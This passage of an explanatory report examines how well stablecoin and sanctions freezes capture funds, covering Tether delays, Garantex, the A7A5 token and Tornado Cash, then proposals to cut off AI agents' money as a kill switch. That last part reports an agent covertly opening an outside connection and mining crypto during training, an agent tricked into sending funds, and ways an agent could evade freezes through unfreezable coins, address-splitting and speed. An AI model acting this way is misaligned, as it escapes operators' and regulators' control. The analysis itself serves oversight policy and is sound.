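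A few very large addresses also dominate the percentages. Ten addresses received 29.4 percent of all the incoming money, and more than 97 percent of what each received had moved out before the freeze. The median frozen Ethereum address had lost nothing, so for at least half of the frozen addresses on Ethereum, the ledger records no loss from the delay. Because of this problem, Bitquery declined to treat its overall shares (81 percent gone on Ethereum and 98.5 percent on Tron) as a finding. The shares in the table are also totals by value, so large addresses could distort them in the same way.

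Money that left an address did not always escape. From the addresses that Tether froze within a week, $629 million went to other addresses that Tether later froze, 2.4 times the total that reached exchanges Bitquery could identify. Some of it may have moved again before the second freeze, but tracking the money instead of the address would probably give a lower leakage rate.

Bitquery examined only addresses that Tether eventually froze, so its audit leaves out other money. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) identified 363,887 malicious or suspicious addresses among the 55 million that had used USDT or USDC on Ethereum. That is nearly 100 times as many as Tether and Circle had frozen there, according to Bitquery's counts. A suspicious address may not belong to a criminal, but the audit does not count money that left these addresses as either frozen or escaped.

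A fairer test would measure from when someone reported a crime, using the address's balance at that moment as W. If a thief's address held $10 million when the victim went to the police and $6 million when Tether froze it, the capture rate would be 60 percent, regardless of how much had passed through the address earlier. Tether and the police have the dates needed for this test, but the ledger does not record them. Until someone runs it, the safest reading is that Tether often acts after much of the money has moved, and that the gain from acting sooner is unknown. Bitquery has a commercial reason to emphasise speed, since its customers can use blockchain data to find suspicious addresses sooner.

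Freezes show little sign of getting faster. In 2026 about a fifth of them came within a week of the first payment, and on Ethereum that share was lower than in 2023.

### Finding the address or executing the freeze?

A delay can occur while someone is still looking for the address, or after the issuer has decided to freeze it. Wu and colleagues give figures for both delays on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded addresses that the issuers later released, services that many people share, and addresses that had never held the coins, which left 1,990 USDT and 123 USDC addresses. They call these "sanctioned", although few were on a government list.

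At least 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were empty when the freeze took effect. Another 12.6 percent and 5.7 percent, respectively, held less than $1,000. These are not rates of evasion, because some owners may have emptied their addresses for ordinary reasons long before anyone considered a freeze. The percentages also count addresses, so they don't measure how much money was lost.

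The higher USDC figure is based on 23 empty addresses, and the researchers' filters removed 64 percent of the USDC addresses but 18 percent of the USDT ones. The figure therefore does not show that Circle is slower than Tether.

The researchers also measured when the money left by counting bursts of transfers that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the address's available funds. The table shows the results for USDT.

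| Time before the freeze | Value that left |
|---|---|
| Last 4 minutes | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | $151 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | $1.55 billion |
| More than 88 days | $2.02 billion |
| Still there when the freeze took effect | $1.41 billion |

Freezing every address about a day earlier would therefore have caught at most about $177 million more. Most of the money had left long before then. In the MidFirst case, nearly all the money that moved did so within hours of the designation. The difference makes sense because Tether does not announce in advance whose tokens it will freeze.

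Tether's procedure caused some of the loss in the final hours. A freeze needs approval from several people, according to Wu and colleagues, and $73.7 million left between the recorded request and its execution, a median delay of 5.3 hours. Bitquery wrote that a single key controls the blacklist and that the code requires no other approval. Both descriptions can be right if the contract accepts commands from one address and several people share control of that address.

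AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* reports that more than $78 million left during this delay on Ethereum and Tron combined. AMLBot sells software for detecting suspicious crypto payments, so it benefits if the gap looks alarming. Its total is barely higher than what Wu and colleagues found on Ethereum alone, so the two counts must differ in period or method. Both totals are in the tens of millions of dollars.

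Far more money seems to escape before an address is found than while the freeze is being executed. The $1.55 billion that left between 88 days and 26.5 hours before the freeze is 21 times the $73.7 million lost during the approval delay. Much of the larger sum may have been ordinary spending, or money that no issuer could have known about in time. But the losses before an address is found would still be larger if at least about 5 percent of that sum could have been stopped. AMLBot's figure of $78 million supports the same conclusion, since it is only about 1.3 percent of the $5.85 billion that Bitquery found at frozen addresses on the same two networks.

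This comparison cannot distinguish a delay in finding an address from a delay in acting on a request to freeze it. If the police asked Tether to freeze an address in March and Tether first recorded the request on the ledger in May, the two months would look like a delay in finding the address.

The approval delay matters more for large sums. Wu and colleagues found only nine bursts of transfers in the last four minutes before a freeze, but the median burst was worth $3.8 million, more than 50 times the median in the earlier periods. An owner with that much at stake has good reason to watch closely for a freeze.

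Tether could remove the delay by letting one employee act alone, but requiring several approvals makes it harder for a careless employee, or a thief with a stolen key, to freeze someone else's funds. The addresses that Tether froze and later released had held $751 million, nearly ten times what AMLBot says escaped during the delay. A slightly slower procedure would be worthwhile if it prevented even a modest share of those freezes.

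### Addresses frozen and later released

Tether has released 1,303 addresses, which make up 11.8 percent of all those it froze and almost 13 percent of the total by value. By comparison, Switzerland released about 2 percent of the Russian assets it had frozen, having found no legal basis for freezing that portion.

Among addresses that were eventually released, the median wait was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. Fewer than one in four on either network were released within 30 days. Bitquery found no published Tether appeal route. The medians exclude addresses still waiting for release, so the typical wait after a mistaken freeze could be longer. The Tron median may look short partly because most freezes there are recent, and an address frozen in early 2026 cannot yet have waited a year.

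Bitquery regards the released addresses as mistakes because blockchain label providers had flagged only four of the 1,303 as illicit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same providers had also never flagged about 95 percent of the addresses that remain frozen. Tether may also release an address after its owner cooperates with an investigation or returns stolen money, and the original freeze may have been justified in those cases.

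The number of releases is therefore only a rough guide to over-blocking. It includes some justified freezes and excludes innocent owners who never got their tokens back. Small holders may be among the most likely to give up, since 1,477 addresses held less than $1,000 when frozen, and for many of their owners a lawyer would cost more than the tokens were worth.

The law firm EMM Legal gives a much lower release rate of 3.6 percent in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026). Timing could explain part of the gap, since Tether released three times as many Tron addresses between January and mid-August 2026 as in all of 2025. The firm also reports that Tether permanently destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025, which would make mistakes harder to correct if they were discovered late.

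On Ethereum, Circle has frozen 808 addresses and reversed 27.6 percent of its freezes, while Tether has frozen 3,058 and reversed 11.3 percent. Circle may make more mistakes or be more willing to correct them, but the ledger cannot show which.

Other people lost $918 million by paying into addresses that Tether had already frozen. These payments reached 29 percent of the frozen addresses. A payer's wallet shows such a transfer as successful, but the recipient can't spend the money unless Tether lifts the freeze. Some payers may have been customers settling legitimate bills, and others may have belonged to the same criminal network as the recipient, so only part of this sum is over-blocking.

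### Garantex: a freeze that closed an exchange

OFAC sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with Russian customers, on 5 April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In the Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, US prosecutors allege that the exchange disguised its addresses so that American companies would unknowingly deal with it. Two of its administrators face charges that no court has yet tested.

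On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the websites and servers of Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The same day, Garantex announced that Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion rubles (about $28 million) and that it was suspending all services, including withdrawals (Interfax-Ukraine, *USA seizes domains of Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, freezes $26 mln*, 2025). The Justice Department said that US authorities had frozen more than $26 million and thanked Tether for its help, so the two figures may include much of the same money.

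Tether blocked these wallets 1,066 days after OFAC designated Garantex. It may have blocked the addresses on OFAC's original list much sooner, but Garantex could keep using new ones. This is another reason why freezing every listed address does not necessarily freeze everything a listed company owns.

Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019, or about $44 million a day, so the $26 million that the authorities froze equalled about 14 hours of its average turnover. Calculating a capture rate would require the balance that Garantex and its customers held on 6 March. Investigators may be able to work out that balance, because they obtained copies of the customer and accounting databases.

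Even so, blocking a small amount stopped the whole exchange. Garantex needed USDT to pay customer withdrawals, and it could no longer use the USDT it held. The freeze also affected customers who may have done nothing wrong, and the Justice Department invited people with a claim to the money to contact the Secret Service.

### Grinex and a ruble token

By August 2025 an exchange called Grinex had largely replaced Garantex and handled billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, US officials said in The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. They also said Garantex had used A7A5, a token tied to the ruble, to help its customers regain access to their accounts. The USDT that Tether had blocked stayed frozen, but the freeze may have done little more than delay customers who accepted the new token.

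The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issues A7A5, which is part of the A7 payments network. Tether helped the US authorities against Garantex, but Old Vector has no reason to freeze tokens at their request, since A7A5 is meant to help Russian companies make cross-border payments. The United States sanctioned Old Vector on 14 August 2025, Newsroom America reported, but this did not give OFAC control of the token's blacklist or of anyone's balance.

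Use of the rouble-backed token grew quickly. By July 2025, transfers totalled more than $40 billion and exceeded $1 billion a day, according to the blockchain research firm Elliptic, cited in Cyprus Mail's *Transfers with rouble backed crypto coin pass 40 billion after July spike* (2025). Reuters could not establish where the money came from or why people were transferring it.

A year later, on 29 July 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported in *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96 percent after Western sanctions on crypto exchanges. Within two weeks the head of Promsvyazbank, the Russian state bank behind A7, boasted that turnover had reached almost $140 billion. Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, concluded that the bank's claim and Elliptic's view that sanctions had nearly choked the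 token could not both be right.

They can both be right, because the bank gave a cumulative total, which never falls. If transfers dropped from $1 billion a day to $40 million, the total would still grow by almost $15 billion a year. The drop in trading is better evidence of the sanctions' effect on the token, though some users may have moved to another part of the A7 network.

The cumulative total is uncertain. The US Treasury's FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion in A7A5 transactions between February 2025 and June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026). One possible reason for the gap is that the ledger records transfers between wallets with the same owner, which a bank may not count as turnover. As with BNP's payments, neither figure measures how much sanctioned wealth escaped.

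Statistics on sanctioned crypto payments can also rise because governments sanction more companies. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, cites an estimate by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs that Russia accounted for most of the roughly $158 billion in sanctions-related volume in 2025. PISM attributes part of this high figure to the decision to sanction the A7 network and to better identification of its addresses.

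Western governments have since focused on the places where people exchange the token. On 23 July 2026 the EU banned transactions with 14 crypto platforms in countries including Georgia, the UAE and Kyrgyzstan, and listed four targets linked to A7, according to TRM Labs' *EU's 21st Package Extends Crypto Sanctions to Third Countries* (2026). It also gave itself the power to ban crypto services from whole countries that help Russia evade sanctions.

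This approach makes sense because A7A5 is of limited use on its own. In RUSI's *Episode 4*, a podcast from October 2026, Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, discussed how the token can be used to move from rubles into USDT. A Chinese supplier may not want ruble tokens but may accept USDT, and once the money is in USDT, Tether can again freeze it. Tether may have little time to do so, and it still has to recognise the address.

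The Russian government still supports the network. Three senior Russian officials joined A7's board in October 2026, two weeks after the United States sanctioned all of A7, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026).

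## Freezing the funds of an autonomous AI agent

Sanctions officials have long frozen the money of people, companies and states. In September 2025 Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments division, proposed using the same financial chokepoints against AI agents. His *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* argues that withdrawing an agent's access to payment systems could serve as a "kill switch". It appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views.

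### The case for cutting off an agent's money

An agent running on rented servers in several countries may have no single off switch. Governments can restrict the chips that developers use to train powerful models, but this gives them little control over a model already in use. Denton therefore looks for something an agent needs after its release, and suggests money. An agent with money can hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising that changes what people think.

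Denton calls financial activity concentrated, detectable and excludable. A few banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most payments, and they can see a payment and refuse it. Governments already rely on them to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Enforcement would not have to be perfect, in his view, as long as it made harmful activity difficult enough. He lists five possible tools:

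- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services
- limits on what these wallets may buy and how much they may spend
- systems that flag an agent's unusual payments and pass them on for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

People would keep their current freedom over their own money, while agents would face extra restrictions. If fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated, governments could relax those restrictions.

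Most of these tools are not strictly asset freezes. Refusing an agent's payments resembles closing Sberbank's correspondent accounts more than blocking VTB's balances, because the owner keeps the money and can look for another way to spend it. That may be enough if the aim is only to stop the agent from buying things. The prepared powers would also shorten the stage when officials are still building a case, which is when oligarchs gained most of their time.

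### Coins that nobody can freeze

Marino and Juels (2025) argue the opposite in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*. Unlike a stablecoin, a currency such as bitcoin has no issuer that a government could order to freeze it. Accounts "generally cannot be frozen", and nobody can reverse a payment. An agent holding such coins could keep spending them after every bank had cut it off.

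An imagined case illustrates the danger. An operator tells an AI agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, and its address does not show who is behind it. The scheme could keep taking victims' money even after someone shut down the agent. Smart contracts can also pay automatically when a job is done, so people might work for an agent they had no reason to trust.

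Denton answers the objection about cryptocurrency in two ways. He argues that most important purchases, such as labour and supplies, still involve the regulated financial system, so an agent has to convert its coins into ordinary money at some point, and the exchange can refuse the conversion. He also expects decentralised networks to develop central points, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. But he accepts that cryptocurrency could prove resilient.

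Marino and Juels concede that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and companies that hold customers' keys can exert control, and several of their proposed defences depend on it. But they argue that people already get around these controls and that an agent could learn to do the same.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an agent can buy what it needs without dealing with any company that would refuse it. That depends on which assets agents hold and which forms of payment sellers accept, both of which are changing.

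### How agents hold money in late 2026

Many commercial agents have no money of their own and spend from a customer's card or bank account with the customer's permission. Card companies are building systems for this. In November 2026, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026), and Mastercard's chief executive described a broad partnership with OpenAI (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). The same trade publication called it a mistake to assume that companies' agents will need their own money (*AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts*, 2026). The customer or the card company can easily stop such an agent's spending by withdrawing the permission.

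Other agents pay in cryptocurrency, mostly for digital services. The payment standard x402, for example, lets websites charge agents small sums automatically. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, found that the money moving through x402 and similar systems is "overwhelmingly stablecoins", since their steady value makes prices easier to handle. This supports Denton, because Tether and Circle can freeze those tokens.

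Even if nobody can freeze an agent's coins, it matters who holds the key that authorises payments. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) distinguishes agents that sign payments alone from agents that hold only one share of a key, with independent devices or security services holding the rest. If the key is shared, the other holders can stop a payment by declining to sign.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) counts dozens of agents already in use that trade cryptocurrency within limits set by people. It places agents that pay for their own operations among the least developed categories. A wallet alone does not make an agent independent. Allen and colleagues point out that a wallet lets an agent pay without anyone's approval, but its operator can still switch off the servers it runs on.

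### What has happened and what people fear

The IC3 survey uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, which may have their own cryptocurrency wallets. Someone might deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The researchers treat such agents as a future danger and list detecting and stopping them as an open research problem.

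The survey cites one study in which models copied themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. This suggests that identity checks like those at banks can be a real obstacle. But AI models have improved quickly since then, so the test is weak evidence about what current models can do. Juels co-edited the survey, so it is not independent of the earlier warning about cryptocurrency.

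The most relevant real incident happened during the training of ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-affiliated team. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's servers early one morning. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. But the alerts kept recurring, and when the team checked the training logs, the alert times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work in return for new coins.

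Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of training the agent by trial and error. They responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

The case shows that an agent can start a money-earning activity without being told to. It does not show that the agent had a plan for the money, and the researchers reported that the agent diverted computing power, not that it received or spent any coins. A freeze would not have stopped the agent, because it took the computing power instead of buying it, and a firewall caught it before money became important.

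Freezing an agent's funds only prevents harm that requires a purchase. The agent could still break into computer systems or use servers that its operator has already paid for, which is a problem for Denton's claim that an agent without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale.

The other incidents that Marino and Juels describe were accidents and thefts. An agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Denton gives a smaller example, in which an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user. None of these agents used money to keep running after its operator had tried to stop it. In the two large cases, the money left in a single payment, so a later freeze would have had to target the recipient.

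### Whose property would a government freeze?

Sanctions law assumes that property has an owner. The main American statute lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, and an AI agent is neither. If a sanctioned Iranian company runs the agent, OFAC can treat the agent's coins as the company's property. If nobody can find the operator, or the agent no longer has one, OFAC may have no owner to designate. An agent run by an American in the United States may also fall outside the statute, and officials would then need another way to freeze its funds, such as a court order.

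Allen and colleagues see a similar gap in the rules on money transfers. US guidance from 2013 regulates exchanges and other businesses that handle cryptocurrency for customers, but not people who only use it. An agent that pays from its own wallet appears to count as a user. The researchers write that if no human directs its payments, it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible.

The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose coins went where). OFAC designated it on 8 August 2022. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. OFAC (2022) listed Tornado Cash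 as an "entity", its term for companies and other organisations.

Much of this entity was software. The designation covered a website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. At least 20 of the contracts were immutable, meaning that nobody could change or remove them, because the developers had permanently given up control. Six users sued, arguing that the law did not let OFAC sanction such software.

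A district court sided with the government, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) held that OFAC could not block the immutable contracts because they were not the property of a foreign national or organisation. The court found that property must be something a person can own, even under OFAC's own definition, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. The judges called OFAC's concern about money laundering legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law.

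The Treasury delisted Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after designating it. According to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury said it had "exercised [its] discretion", presenting the delisting as a choice rather than something the court had forced.

The ruling restricts OFAC less than it may seem to. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, software that someone still controls could count as property, and a group that governs software by voting could count as a person. The ruling was also about code, not anyone's coins. An agent's coins are clearly something a person can own, though it is difficult to say who owns them. The ruling would therefore matter most for programs that an agent had released and could no longer control, such as the imagined pyramid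 scheme.

That legal question mostly doesn't matter for stablecoins in practice, because Tether and Circle already freeze many addresses that are on no sanctions list, and their code works the same way whether the holder is a person or a program. Bank accounts are also less of a problem, because banks must identify their customers. The legal gap is therefore widest for the coins that are also technically hardest to freeze.

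### What the designation did to Tornado Cash

The Treasury lost in court, but by then most of Tornado Cash's users had left. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) tracks Tornado Cash's deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains up to June 2025. On Ethereum, the largest of the three, users made more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week before the designation. Within a month of it, Tornado Cash activity on all three had fallen by more than 90 percent, and it remained low after the delisting.

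Tornado Cash's software kept working throughout, and Cristodaro and colleagues attribute the fall in its use to the people and companies around it. Wallet providers disabled access or displayed warnings, firms that pass transactions to the blockchains refused its traffic, and well-known developers distanced themselves from it. Use fell almost as steeply on the two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. This is good evidence for Denton's view that decentralised systems still depend on intermediaries who respond to legal threats.

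The study could not show whether users moved to other services, though, and it had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison. A mixer is also unusually fragile because it hides each user among all the others, so every departure makes it less useful to those who stay. An agent's wallet works without other users, so a threat that drove users away from Tornado Cash could have much less effect on it.

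Tornado Cash's pools on Ethereum had held more than 200,000 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months as withdrawals exceeded deposits. The designation did badly at capturing funds but worked very well at making people stop using the service. This drop in use is the more relevant result for an agent if the aim is to stop it from acting.

Lawful users also lost a service they valued. Tyler Almeida, one of the six who sued, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the payment to him.

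### How an agent differs from an oligarch

Governments gave the oligarchs they sanctioned in 2022 at least four weeks' warning before designating them. An agent might get none, since nobody would need to threaten it in public. That would make a freeze more effective, particularly if officials had prepared their powers in advance. But the first refused payment could warn the agent that its other assets might be frozen too. Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers would therefore have to act at the same time, and the EU, Britain and the United States often failed to do this when designating people.

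It is easier to identify whose funds to freeze inside the banking system than outside it. If an agent spends from a company's account, the bank already knows whose account it is. Knowing the name may not be enough, however. Abramovich's name was equally well known, but his trusts had made his children the beneficiaries. A cryptocurrency address does not reveal whether its holder is a person or a program, so investigators might not realise that they were looking for an agent.

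An agent also has a clear speed advantage wherever a human must review an alert or approve a freeze. MidFirst's customers made their first payment 84 minutes after their designation, and Wise's specialists did not work weekends. An agent can respond in seconds at any hour. Even Tether's typical delay of about five hours between a recorded request and a freeze would be a long time for software. Speed is much less useful against a limit that a bank's software applies automatically to every payment.

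An agent can also spread its funds across many accounts more easily than an oligarch can, though only in cryptocurrency. Creating another address costs almost nothing, while opening another bank account means passing another identity check. An oligarch can spread his wealth across many companies, but someone has to set up and run each one. However, once investigators have identified one address, they can follow transfers between it and others, an advantage they lack with shell companies.

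An agent that moves its own coins does not need the trustees, relatives and business partners the oligarchs relied on, so governments have fewer chances to stop it. But it has no spouse or old colleague who will hold property for it out of loyalty. For physical work it must hire strangers, whom governments can threaten with penalties. Marino and Juels worry that automatic payment would make strangers easier to recruit. It might, but they could still be prosecuted.

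The need for ordinary money is Denton's best argument today, and the one most likely to weaken. An oligarch wants houses and school places, and sellers of those usually expect payment through a bank. An agent mainly needs computing power. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a future system in which agents earn cryptocurrency and use it to buy computing power and energy without any human payment method. If this became common, an agent could do without exchanges, but it would still need someone to sell it computing power. Governments could put pressure on those sellers, much as the United States put pressure on foreign banks that served Russia.

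An AI agent's funds are probably easier to freeze than an oligarch's if the agent uses the banking system, but probably harder if it holds the keys to its own cryptocurrency and finds sellers who accept it as payment.

### A hypothetical freeze

Suppose a harmful agent can draw on $1 million, with $500,000 in its operator's bank accounts, $300,000 in stablecoins and $200,000 in coins that nobody can freeze. Assume that a freeze catches 95 percent of the bank money and 60 percent of the stablecoins. The last column shows what happens if a warning gives the agent time to convert all its stablecoins into coins that nobody can freeze.

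| Where the money is | Amount | Frozen without warning | Frozen after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's bank accounts | $500,000 | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| Stablecoins | $300,000 | $180,000 | $0 |
| Coins that nobody can freeze | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $655,000 | $475,000 |

The capture rate is 65.5 percent without a warning and 47.5 percent with one. Nobody has measured a capture rate for an agent, so the 95 and 60 percent figures are assumptions.

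The example still shows where improvement would matter. The total frozen would rise by only $25,000 if the banks froze everything they could, and by $120,000 if the stablecoin issuers did. Even a perfect freeze by both would cover no more than 80 percent of the agent's funds, because the agent already held the rest in coins that no one could freeze. The Russian central bank's gold limited the freeze of its reserves in the same way, on a larger scale.

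Whether the freeze stops the agent depends on what it needs to buy. The agent keeps $345,000 without a warning and $525,000 with one, so it could afford a single $400,000 purchase only if it had a warning. If it only needs $1,000 a day for computing power, it could run for 345 days even after a freeze without warning. Officials would then have to find another way to stop it, such as persuading the company that rents it servers to switch them off.

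The operator's $500,000 may also not belong in the calculation. Suppose the operator is an honest company whose malfunctioning agent had permission to spend only $50,000 of that money. In that case, the agent controlled $550,000 in total, and the freeze without a warning caught $227,500 of it, a capture rate of about 41 percent. The other $427,500 frozen at the bank would be over-blocking, and the company might have needed it for wages. Withdrawing the agent's permission to spend would have protected the bank money without freezing the company's accounts.

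### Spending limits set in advance

Denton's proposed spending limits avoid much of the race between the agent and the bank. The most an agent can spend before someone cuts it off is then:

Maximum spending = daily limit × latency in days

With a limit of $1,000 a day and MidFirst's latency of 14 days, an agent could spend at most $14,000, however quickly it reacted. Without a limit, it could spend the whole $500,000 within minutes.

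The same idea can work with cryptocurrency if the operator builds it into the wallet. Allen and colleagues suggest combining spending caps with "circuit breakers", which automatically suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that require a human signature. A $1,000 spending cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip, which a freeze could not have reversed.

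Such limits depend on the operator's cooperation. Someone who wants an agent to cause harm is unlikely to register its wallet or restrict its spending, so the harmful agents on a register would mostly be ones that went wrong by accident. Most incidents so far have been accidents, which is a good reason to have limits. To freeze the funds of a malicious operator's agent, officials would have to find the person behind an unregistered wallet, much as they now look for the people behind shell companies.
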